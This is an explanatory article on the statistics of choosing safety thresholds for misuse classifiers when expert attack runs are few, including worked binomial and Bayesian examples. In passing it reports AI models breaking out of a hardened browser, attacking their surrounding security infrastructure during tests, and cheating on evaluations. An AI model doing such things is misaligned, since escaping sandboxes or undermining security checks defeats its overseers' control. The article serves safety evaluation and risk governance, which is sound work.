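# Choosing deployment thresholds for AI safety when evaluation runs are scarce

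## What is being set, and why the runs are few

A deployment threshold is a cut-off that a developer sets before releasing an AI system and that governs how the system acts afterwards. A typical example is the threshold for a misuse classifier, a separate model that reads exchanges between users and a chatbot and scores each one from 0 to 1 for how harmful it looks. The system blocks any exchange whose score reaches the threshold and lets the rest through. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more innocent questions.

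The developer has to attack the system and count how often harmful exchanges get through at each candidate threshold, because the right value can't be determined from the classifier alone. When one serious attack takes a specialist days to prepare, the developer may have only a few dozen results, and may still have to assure a regulator or its own board that no more than a stated share of attacks gets through. The statistics for this situation are old and mostly simple. The difficulty is that a small count is consistent with a wide range of success rates for attacks, and the person choosing the threshold has to decide whether to work from the best-fitting rate or the whole range.

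### Three things called a threshold

Engineers, evaluators and risk managers all speak of thresholds and mean different things by the word.

For an engineer, the threshold is a number inside the running system. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) describes a general pattern in which the system computes a loss for each prompt and answer. The loss can be a measure of safety, and the system returns a refusal message whenever it exceeds a number τ. The developer can set τ from a calibration dataset, a sample of prompts that resembles future use and was not used in training. A lower τ blocks more bad answers, but Dobriban points out that the extra refusals make the system less useful.

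An evaluator's threshold is a cutoff score on a test of the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the term "capability threshold" for a level of ability beyond which a model poses too much risk without further safeguards. A company compares its evaluation results with that level. A model that reaches it has shown a dangerous ability, and the company then has to add safeguards or hold back the release.

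Koessler and colleagues define a risk manager's threshold as a limit on the acceptable level of estimated risk, stated in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm. Their examples come from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year. Both figures set a result that the designer has to achieve, rather than specifying the parts of the aircraft or reactor.

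In 2024 Koessler and colleagues thought estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide releases by themselves. They recommended that companies state a limit on risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding. Companies can follow the same order with a blocking score, first stating a limit on harm and then looking for a cut-off that keeps to it. This is a little easier because a tester can measure the share of attacks that a classifier misses and check it against a cap, whereas the total risk from a model depends on who attacks it, how often and with what result. However, a cap on missed attacks guarantees less than a cap on risk.

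Below, "threshold" on its own means the cut-off inside the system, and "risk limit" means the highest rate of harmful failure that the decision-maker will accept. Choosing a deployment threshold therefore means choosing a cut-off that keeps the rate of harmful failure within the risk limit. A blocking score of 0.1 is easy to confuse with a risk limit of 10%, but a classifier's scores need not correspond to any real frequency of harm.

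### What one run costs

An evaluation run is one complete, scored trial of the system, and many runs are cheap. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents (models that use tools to work through a task in many steps), took 21,730 runs and about $40,000, or under two dollars per run. Ordinary harmless traffic costs even less. Runs that resemble a serious threat are scarce because they take a long time or a skilled person, and often both.

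Long tasks alone can make an evaluation expensive. The same article estimates that one evaluation on PaperBench, a benchmark on which an agent must replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 for 20 papers, or nearly $500 a paper, at the prices of o1, an older OpenAI model. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes a more expensive case. Epoch gave five models one attempt at each of 68 unsolved mathematical problems, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 for GPT-6 Astra, which solved two problems; the other four models solved none. Further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, on larger budgets, raised the number of solved problems to five and the total cost to over $220,000.

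Some years ago, testers of question-and-answer benchmarks found that they could drop most of the questions, cutting computing by a factor of 100 to 200, and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the reduction at a factor of 2 to 3.5, because each item is a long chain of steps with its own variation. A shortcut that preserves rankings is also of little use to someone who needs to know the rate of a rare failure.

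Human time is harder to buy than compute. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how long a software task AI agents can complete, rates each task by the time a skilled person needs for it. Version 1.1 of its suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 take 8 hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31. The other 26 carry estimates. The thin supply of long tasks shows in the results. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. That was already an improvement. With the 14 long tasks of the older suite, the top of the interval stood at 4.4 times the estimate, against 2.3 times with 31. (METR corrected a mistake in its method in March 2026, so the exact figures have since moved.)

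Evaluations also take calendar time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one evaluation of roughly 1,000 runs typically takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs should in theory finish in about a day. It takes longer because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and reviewers have to check whether the agent cheated in suspicious runs.

Government testers also have few runs to work with. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI later reported that a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10. For three other models, AISI averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and only 5 up to 100 million.

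Physical trials are slower still. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with the laboratory work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 novices and gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours in total. Nine people completed the core sequence of tasks, four with language models and five without.

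Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result of a trial of 153 people thus depended on nine successes. Any test of a good safeguard has the same problem, because the informative events are rare. The models being tested also changed during the trial, because OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new one during the eight weeks and participants received both partway through.

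### Why repeats do not fill the gap

Sending the same attack again takes no expert time, because the prompt already exists, but the extra run mostly measures how well that one prompt works.

The mathematical problems show how strongly results can cluster. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom report every problem that GPT-6 Astra attempted more than once. It solved one problem in 6 of 6 attempts, another in 4 of 4, and three more in 2 of 4, 1 of 3 and 1 of 3. It solved none of the other 56 problems in a total of 172 attempts. Overall, it succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, about 7%. If every attempt had been an independent draw with a 7% chance of success, the probability of solving a given problem six times out of six would have been less than one in six million. The budgets and agent set-ups varied between attempts, but that can hardly explain such strong clustering. The model could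 solve some of the problems but not most of them, and Epoch could not learn much about the next problem from further attempts at the same one.

METR, which runs each task six times, found something similar on ordinary software tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. For those two-thirds of the tasks, one run would have given the same result as six. Likewise, a tester who sends one attack prompt a hundred times measures that attack very well but learns little about what a different attacker would try.

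The supply of fresh test material also shrinks over time. Once someone publishes a solution to a problem, later models may train on it, and then the problem no longer tests what it used to. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, two months after Epoch announced the benchmark. Similarly, once a developer trains a classifier on an expert's attack, that attack is no longer a fair test of the classifier.

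### A worked example

In this invented example, with numbers small enough to check by hand, a developer is about to release a chatbot behind a misuse classifier. Experts attack the chatbot and produce 40 harmful exchanges. Each exchange takes one expert two days, so all 40 take 80 expert-days. The classifier scores every exchange once, and the developer counts how many of the 40 would get through at each of five candidate thresholds.

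A threshold's miss rate is the share of all such attacks that get through. Its false-block rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the safeguard stops. The developer knows the false-block rates well because harmless traffic is plentiful and easy to collect. Before testing began, the decision-maker wrote down a risk limit of a 10% miss rate.

| Threshold | Missed, out of 40 | Observed miss rate | False-block rate |
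|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.5% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 5% | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 10% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 17.5% | 0.5% |

Out of 100,000 harmless exchanges, the system stops 8,000 at a threshold of 0.1 and 500 at 0.5, so the developer has good reason to want a high threshold.

All five rows come from the same 40 exchanges. The exchange that gets through at 0.2 is also one of the two that get through at 0.3, and so on down the table. The developer could easily add more thresholds, but would still have only 40 runs.

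### From a count to a miss rate

The risk limit applies to the true miss rate, which is the share of attacks that would get through if experts kept attacking in the same way indefinitely. The table gives only the observed share, so we have to infer the true rate from it. For example, at a threshold of 0.3 the classifier missed 2 out of 40 exchanges. We write θ for the true miss rate at that threshold and assume that each attack is an independent draw with the same chance θ of getting through.

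The likelihood is the probability of the observed result for a supposed value of θ. There are 780 ways to pick which 2 of the 40 exchanges get through, so

L(θ) = 780 × θ² × (1 − θ)³⁸

The probability of two misses in 40 would be 0.28 if θ were 5%, 0.14 if it were 10%, and below 0.01 if it were 20%. The likelihood peaks at 5%, the observed miss rate (2/40). The data are half as probable at 10%, the risk limit, as at 5%, so they are weak evidence against a true miss rate of 10%.

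A likelihood is a probability of the data, so to get a probability for θ, the developer also needs a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of θ was before the runs. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every miss rate between 0 and 100% as equally plausible. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product to sum to 1 over all values of θ. The result is the posterior, the distribution for θ after the runs.

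For this kind of count the calculation has a closed form. A Beta(a, b) distribution has a density proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹ and a mean of a/(a + b). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). The likelihood of k misses in n runs is proportional to θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and multiplying the two gives

posterior = Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1)

Each miss adds one to the first number and each successful block adds one to the second. Two misses in 40 attacks give Beta(3, 39), and one more block would make the posterior Beta(3, 40).

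Beta(3, 39) peaks at 5%, like the likelihood, but its mean is 3/42, or 7.1%. The true miss rate cannot be below zero but could be well above 5%, so the distribution has a long tail toward higher rates. The posterior probability that θ is at or below the 10% risk limit is 79%. With no misses, as at a threshold of 0.1, the posterior is Beta(1, 41), and its mean is still 2.4%.

Two kinds of interval summarise this sort of uncertainty, and people often confuse them. A 95% credible interval comes from the posterior and contains θ with 95% probability, given the prior and the assumptions about the runs. Cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end of Beta(3, 39) gives an interval from 1.5% to 16.5%. A 95% confidence interval uses no prior. It comes from a procedure whose intervals would cover the true value at least 95% of the time if the whole test were repeated many times, so the 95% is not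 the probability that θ lies in this particular interval. The standard exact method keeps every value of θ for which the probability of 2 or more misses and the probability of 2 or fewer misses are both at least 2.5%. It gives 0.6% to 16.9%. Both intervals extend well above the 10% risk limit, although the classifier missed only 5% of the attacks.

With only ten runs, the range of plausible success rates is much wider. By the same method, the 3 successes in 10 that AISI recorded for Claude Mythos Preview on that simulated network are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. The later version's 6 in 10 is consistent with anything from 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap so much that the counts alone cannot establish an improvement.

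Hong and colleagues reported both a confidence interval and a credible interval for their trial. Novices with language models completed the core sequence of tasks at 0.79 times the rate of the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A Bayesian model estimated the same ratio at 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that the language models helped. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of 1, the value for no effect. They also rest on different evidence, because the Bayesian model drew on the trial's five separate tasks as well, and the group with language models had the higher success rate in four of them.

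## Stating the acceptable risk, and what a number of runs can show

Someone has to choose the standard of proof for deciding whether a threshold is good enough to release, since neither a posterior nor an interval settles that. They have to choose it before the runs, because the results will give the developer a reason to weaken it.

In the worked example, the classifier missed 1 attack in 40 at a threshold of 0.2. An upper confidence bound is the highest true miss rate consistent with the data at a stated confidence. For 1 miss in 40, it is 11.3% at 95% confidence and 9.4% at 90%. Because the risk limit is 10%, a decision-maker who requires 90% confidence can approve 0.2, but one who requires 95% must use 0.1, which blocks 5,000 more of every 100,000 harmless exchanges. A team that sees the count before choosing a confidence level will probably accept 90%, because it allows the higher threshold.

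### What to write down before testing

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) proposes that developers register their harm categories, the rates they want to detect, their sampling plan and their decision criteria before deciding on a release. For a single threshold, this means recording the harmful event, the risk limit, the required confidence, the consequences of each kind of error, and what happens if the evidence is inconclusive.

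Defining the harmful event includes deciding what counts as one trial. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts (1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.3% to 3.1%). But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Users receive individual responses, and the rate per response can't be calculated from the published figures. In the worked example, the event is a harmful exchange that gets past the classifier, and one trial, or run, is one complete expert attack. An attack counts as one run even if the expert sends a hundred probes over two days, adjusting each to the previous reply.

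A risk limit is easier to judge when it is expressed as a number of events. If the developer expects 50 serious attacks a year, a 10% miss rate lets five through, and the decision-maker can judge whether five is tolerable. Whoever sets the limit also has to specify whether it applies to each attempt or to each attacker, because someone who gets ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

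The worked example uses a required confidence of 95%, which is a common convention. A decision-maker who fears a miss much more than a delay should set it higher.

With 40 runs, even a good safeguard will most likely get an inconclusive result. The upper bound on the miss rate, at 95% confidence, falls below the 10% limit only if there are no misses. A classifier with a true miss rate of 5%, half the limit, would have no misses in only 13% of such tests. With 100 runs, up to four misses would be allowed and the same classifier would pass 44% of the time, but the runs would take 200 expert-days.

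The developer should therefore decide in advance what it will do if a test is inconclusive. It might use a lower threshold, release only to vetted customers, or do a fixed number of further runs. The number must be fixed because ordinary confidence bounds are not valid if the tester stops as soon as the results look good.

### From the cost of errors to a standard of evidence

Kaur derives the standard of evidence from the costs. Suppose the system is either unsafe or acceptable. Releasing an unsafe system costs C₁, and delaying an acceptable one needlessly costs C₂. Their ratio, L = C₁/C₂, is the loss ratio. The expected cost of releasing is the probability that the system is unsafe times C₁, and the expected cost of waiting is the probability that it is acceptable times C₂. Releasing is the cheaper choice when

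P(unsafe | data) / P(acceptable | data) ≤ 1/L

The left side is the posterior odds that the system is unsafe. By Bayes' rule these equal the prior odds, held before the test, multiplied by the likelihood ratio Λ. This is the probability of the data if the system is unsafe, divided by their probability if it is acceptable. Substituting and rearranging gives the cut-off for the evidence:

Λ ≤ τ, where τ = 1/(L × prior odds)

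Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and initially thinks the system is equally likely to be acceptable or unsafe. Then τ is 0.01, and the developer needs a result that is at least a hundred times as probable from an acceptable system as from an unsafe one. If the regulator initially thinks the system is four times as likely to be acceptable as unsafe, τ rises to 0.04, and if it thinks the system is four times as likely to be unsafe as acceptable, τ falls to 0.0025.

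The same formula links the loss ratio L to the required confidence. Odds of 1/L correspond to a probability of 1/(L + 1), so requiring a 95% probability that the system is acceptable means setting L at 19. A decision-maker who believes an unsafe release is a hundred times worse than a delay should require about 99%.

I​n the worked example, let "unsafe" mean a true miss rate of 10% and "acceptable" a rate of 5%. With L = 19 and even prior odds, τ is 0.053. At a threshold of 0.3 the classifier missed 2 attacks in 40, a result about half as probable at 10% as at 5%, so Λ is 0.51. That is nowhere near enough. At a threshold of 0.1 it missed none, and

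Λ = (0.90/0.95)⁴⁰ = 0.115

This also falls short, although 40 clean runs put the 95% upper bound below the limit. The two tests disagree because the upper bound shows only whether a 10% miss rate is too high to fit the data, while the likelihood ratio compares 10% with 5%. Forty clean runs would be a little surprising at 5% as well. If "acceptable" meant a miss rate of 3%, the same runs would give a ratio of 0.050 and just pass. The developer therefore has to write down both the acceptable and the unsafe miss rate, or use a posterior over the whole range of rates.

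The prior odds are the easiest part of this formula to abuse. A developer that trusts its own classifier will start from favourable odds and conclude that it needs little evidence. Starting from even odds is no more correct, but it stops the developer's optimism from reducing the evidence required.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the true miss rate is p and the runs are independent. The probability of no misses in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound after a clean sheet is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

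p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Kaur traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 40 runs, the exact bound is 7.2%, and the rule gives 7.5%.

The rule also gives the number of clean runs that a risk limit requires. A limit of 10% requires 29, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995. At two expert-days per attack, 2,995 runs would take one specialist about 6,000 days, or 27 years of work, and a single miss would increase the number of runs required.

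Kaur calculates what the stricter likelihood-ratio test would take, with L at 100, even prior odds, and an acceptable system defined as one with half the harm rate of an unsafe one. The likelihood ratio for a clean sheet is

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Setting this equal to 0.01 and solving for n gives a sample-size floor, the smallest clean test that meets the standard. Kaur gives the floors for rates of 1% and below, and the floor for 10% comes from the same formula.

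| Harm rate to rule out | Clean runs for a 95% upper bound | Clean runs for Kaur's floor (L = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 86 |
| 1% | 299 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 92,097 |

Each tenfold reduction in the unsafe rate multiplies the minimum number of runs by about ten. The minimum also depends on the rate considered acceptable. If the acceptable rate were a tenth of the unsafe rate instead of half, the minimum for an unsafe rate of 1% would drop from 915 runs to 509, because a set of runs with no failures distinguishes distant rates more easily than close ones. A developer who quotes the 915 figure should therefore state the two rates being compared.

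For a fixed budget, the formula gives the lowest harm rate at which a clean test can meet the standard. With 40 runs and τ = 0.01, that rate is about 20%. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the largest feasible benchmark and finds that it cannot produce even a twofold shift in the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that for such harms, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not claim that any particular weapons-related harm is that rare, since nobody has good estimates of the rates.

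### What existing test suites could certify

Kaur applies this arithmetic to eight public evaluation suites. If a model's harm rate is 1%, it takes 299 prompts to keep the chance of seeing no harmful responses below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have that many. But a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful responses 59% of the time on AdvBench, which has 520 harmful requests, and 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313. Even on the largest suite, which has 2,100 items, seeing no harmful responses would not rule out harm rates up to 0.14%.

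Comparing two models is harder. Kaur simulated tests of whether a new model had halved a 1% harm rate. The chance of detecting the improvement ranged from 15% to 59% across the suites, and reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

The paper is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security vendor. Kaur describes its mathematics as elementary, and anyone can check the floors with a calculator. The audit is weaker evidence, because Kaur assumed the harm rates and took only the number of prompts from each suite. Two of the suites do not test for harmful answers. XSTest contributes 250 harmless prompts that measure excessive refusal, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The audit therefore shows what tests of these sizes could establish, regardless of what they contain.

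Kaur also compares a run with no failures to a run with one. A single failure is alarming only where failures should be very rare. At a harm rate of 0.1%, seeing no failures on 520 prompts multiplies the odds of an unsafe system by only 0.77, while one failure multiplies them by 1.54. At 1%, both results count in the model's favour, because an unsafe model would have failed about five times. One failure divides the odds by nearly seven, and no failures divides them by almost fourteen.

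So far every prompt or attack has counted as a draw from the same pool. A skilled attacker can learn more from each run by choosing attacks that separate safe systems from unsafe ones. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign divides the odds that a system is unsafe by nine, and three divide them by more than 700. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match one failed campaign. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable systems, even five failures would divide the odds by less than eight. Kaur uses these success rates as illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a real procedure. To measure the 90% rate, a tester would have to run the campaign against a model already known to be unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but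 almost never report the result.

Forty expert attacks could therefore provide more evidence than forty prompts from a list, but if the attacks resemble each other, they could provide less than forty independent runs. The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in each related group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If eight experts had each written five of the forty attacks, and ρ were 0.1, the forty would carry about as much information as 29 independent ones, which is the minimum for a 10% limit. The correction is rough, and Kaur recommends a model that represents the grouping directly.

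### Why the usual error bars fail

Many evaluation reports calculate their error bars from the normal distribution. The central limit theorem justifies this for large samples: the average of many independent results follows a bell curve, whatever the individual results look like. With an observed rate p̂ in n runs, the 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

When the classifier misses no attacks, the observed miss rate p̂ is zero and the 95% normal-approximation interval has zero width. The formula therefore gives a miss rate of exactly zero whether the classifier blocked three attacks or forty. For 1 miss in 40, the interval runs from −2.3% to 7.3%. A negative miss rate is impossible, but the upper end is the dangerous one because it lies below the 10% limit. A developer using this formula would approve a threshold of 0.2, even though the exact interval for the same result extends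 to 13.2%.

In the machine-learning conference paper *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how often such intervals contain the true value. They drew 100 values for a model's true accuracy, uniformly between 0 and 1 in the basic case. For each value they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in total. They calculated intervals by several methods and counted how many contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the normal method's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

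That figure averages over all levels of accuracy, but coverage gets worse as accuracy approaches 100%, which is where a safeguard operates. With 40 runs and a true miss rate of 5%, the normal interval has 87% coverage under the binomial distribution. At a true miss rate of 2%, coverage is only 55%, because 45% of such tests record no misses and produce an interval of zero width at 0%.

The bootstrap, another popular method, draws new samples at random from the observed results and measures how much they vary. It fails in the same way, because if all forty attacks were blocked, every new sample also contains only blocked attacks and there is no variation to measure. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval from a uniform prior or the Wilson interval, an older formula that gives sensible results near zero. They consider the exact method needlessly wide. With no successful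 attacks in 40 runs, the choice hardly matters, because the upper ends of the three 95% intervals lie between 8.6% and 8.8%. The exact interval's guarantee holds at every true rate, not just on average, which is worth a little extra width when the result decides a release.

In simulations with questions in related groups, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping reached the right coverage at every sample size. The normal method did not achieve this even with a correction for grouped data.

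The normal formula gives less absurd results in the middle of the range. AISI recorded 3 completions in 10 attempts for Claude Mythos Preview, for which the formula gives an interval of 2% to 58%. For the later version's 6 in 10, it gives 30% to 90%. Each endpoint is within about seven percentage points of the corresponding endpoint of the exact interval.

Comparing two results directly is more informative than checking whether their intervals overlap. If both versions had the same chance of success, the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, would be 37% by Fisher's exact test. With a uniform prior for each version, the posterior probability that the later one is better is 90%. Bowyer and colleagues point out that Fisher's test is very cautious with small samples, which explains some of the difference. Neither result is proof, but an improvement is more likely than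 not. AISI had another reason to think the later version was better, because it also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before.

Rankings based on small counts are also unreliable. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 completed the first network in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. AISI later reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The exact interval for 2 of 10 is 3% to 56%, so the change could easily be noise.

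A model that fails in a handful of runs may still succeed fairly often. AISI gave four earlier models five attempts each at the full budget, and none of them completed the network. By the exact method, no success in five attempts is consistent with a success rate as high as 45%, and no success in ten with a rate as high as 26%. AISI also counted how many of the 32 steps each model completed, which helps because a model that stops halfway every time is probably further from success than its lack of successes alone would suggest.

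### Who has to prove what

With only forty runs, which thresholds pass depends on which side has to prove its case. Suppose we test each of the five thresholds in the worked example separately, at 95% confidence. If the developer must show that the miss rate is below 10%, only the strictest threshold, 0.1, passes. If a critic must show that it is above 10%, all five pass, including the loosest, 0.5, where the classifier missed 7 of 40 attacks. A true miss rate of exactly 10% would produce seven or more misses about one time in ten, which is too often for the critic to rule it out at 95% confidence.

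The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. For the most advanced models, the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to set out in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable. They may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. Otherwise they must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards, and assess the risk again.

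The chapter also requires companies to build in a safety margin that allows for the possibility that models will improve after the assessment, that testers failed to bring out a model's full abilities, or that users will get round the safeguards. Before release, a company has to justify its margin to the EU's AI Office and describe the conditions under which the justification would fail.

The chapter doesn't specify the size of the margin or the confidence required. It mentions sample size and statistical power only as examples of how a company might show its evaluations are sound, and it allows risk estimates in words as well as numbers. A developer who has written down the five entries can work out the part of the margin that comes from having few runs. With a 10% limit and 95% confidence, the observed miss rate has to be 0% in 40 runs, no more than 4% in 100, and no more than about 8%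 in 1,000. More runs can therefore remove most of this part of the margin. They don't reduce the parts needed for the other items on the list, and a company that expects attackers to improve needs a further allowance for that.

OpenAI takes a similar approach when it classifies a model's dangerous abilities. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company has treated models as over a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had reached it, even without direct evidence that they had. OpenAI also treats the best result from a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since the model may later do better with improved tools and prompting.

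In August 2026 OpenAI applied this to Astra, a model then in development. After a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026). A model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the lower level, High, needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also planned to slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

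The caution turned out to be right. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, after experts had watched it break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. This finding didn't require a large sample because, as Kaur points out, one reproduced success is strong evidence that a model can do something, while any number of failures is only weak evidence that it can't. This asymmetry is a good argument for OpenAI's default, at least for abilities, because waiting for proof of danger would have meant developing a Critical model for several weeks under weaker controls. But we can't tell from one case how often the same caution delays a harmless model.

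OpenAI's public standard for safeguards is less exact. The Preparedness Framework allows release when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI judged that Astra's did. The model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it has further layers of protection besides refusals. *Path to Astra* does not state a maximum miss rate for release or how confident OpenAI had to be that the safeguards met it. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The standard may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework.

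One of OpenAI's results shows why the number of runs matters. In simulated tests with tempting shortcuts, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of runs, and its successor, Astra, never did. The text of the announcement does not give the number of runs. Even ten runs would be enough to show that Astra does this less often, because a model with Sol's rate would have less than a 1 in 3,000 chance of making no attempts in ten runs. But the number is needed to estimate how low Astra's rate is. No attempts in 20 runs would be consistent with a rate of up to 14%, and none in 1,000 with a rate of up to 0.3%. Such counts are often missing: Kaur looked through nine public disclosures from frontier developers and found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

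## Finding the single best-fitting setting

Once the decision-maker has set a risk limit, the developer needs a candidate threshold to check against it. This is usually the best-fitting setting, the single value that scores best on the observed runs, reported without any estimate of uncertainty. Developers find it by keeping a default, trying a grid of values, fitting a curve or running an optimiser, roughly in increasing order of resources required.

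### Keeping the default

Keeping the supplier's default threshold, which is usually 0.5 for misuse classifiers, requires no evaluation runs. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested this default on a benchmark of 21,640 prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. They varied the threshold of three models and calculated the F1 score at each value. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of blocked items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that the model blocks, or one minus the miss rate).

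For ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, which Google and Meta trained to detect harmful content, F1 peaked at a threshold near 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. Results for Gemma-3-it 27B, a general chat model used as a classifier, hardly changed with the threshold, and the model tended to flag too much. None of the three gave mid-range scores to ambiguous content, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that an item is ambiguous.

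Adopting 0.1 as the new default would be a mistake, because the threshold that maximizes F1 depends on the share of harmful exchanges in the test set. In the worked example, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless exchanges, F1 is highest at a threshold of 0.2. If only one exchange in a thousand is harmful, F1 is highest at 0.5, the loosest of the five thresholds. F1 also doesn't take a risk limit into account.

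### Trying a grid of values

In a grid search, the developer lists some candidate values, tests each one and keeps the best. The simplest rule for the worked example is to take the highest threshold whose observed miss rate is within the limit. This gives a threshold of 0.4, where the classifier missed 4 of 40 attacks, exactly 10%.

The choice of 0.4 has no margin. With a uniform prior, the posterior for its miss rate is Beta(5, 37), which gives only a 39% probability that the true rate is within the limit. A threshold with a true miss rate of 15% would pass the rule 26% of the time. The choice is also unstable, because if one more attack had scored just under 0.4, the rule would have given 0.3 and nearly doubled the number of false blocks.

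The grid needs no extra runs here because the classifier scores each exchange once, and the developer can apply any threshold to the scores afterwards. Many other settings need new runs for each value. For example, a limit on the number of attempts before a user is locked out changes what attackers do, so attacks made under one limit don't show what would happen under another. Forty runs split across five limits give eight runs per limit. Two such settings with five values each make 25 combinations, which leaves fewer than two runs per combination.

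Engineers who can simulate their system also have to multiply the number of settings by the number of runs each setting needs. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2023) examines how good an aircraft's cameras must be to keep the risk of a near-collision acceptable. The paper describes the camera system by three numbers, and a moderately fine grid of their values had 3,528 combinations. At 10,000 simulated encounters per combination, the full grid took about 35 million encounters.

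### Fitting a risk curve

With a grid, the developer estimates the miss rate at each threshold separately. If the miss rate changes smoothly with the threshold, the developer can instead fit a curve to all the results, so that every run informs the estimate at every threshold. The maximum-likelihood curve is the one under which the observed data are most probable.

One simple curve for the worked example is

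θ(t) = c × (t/0.5)ᵏ

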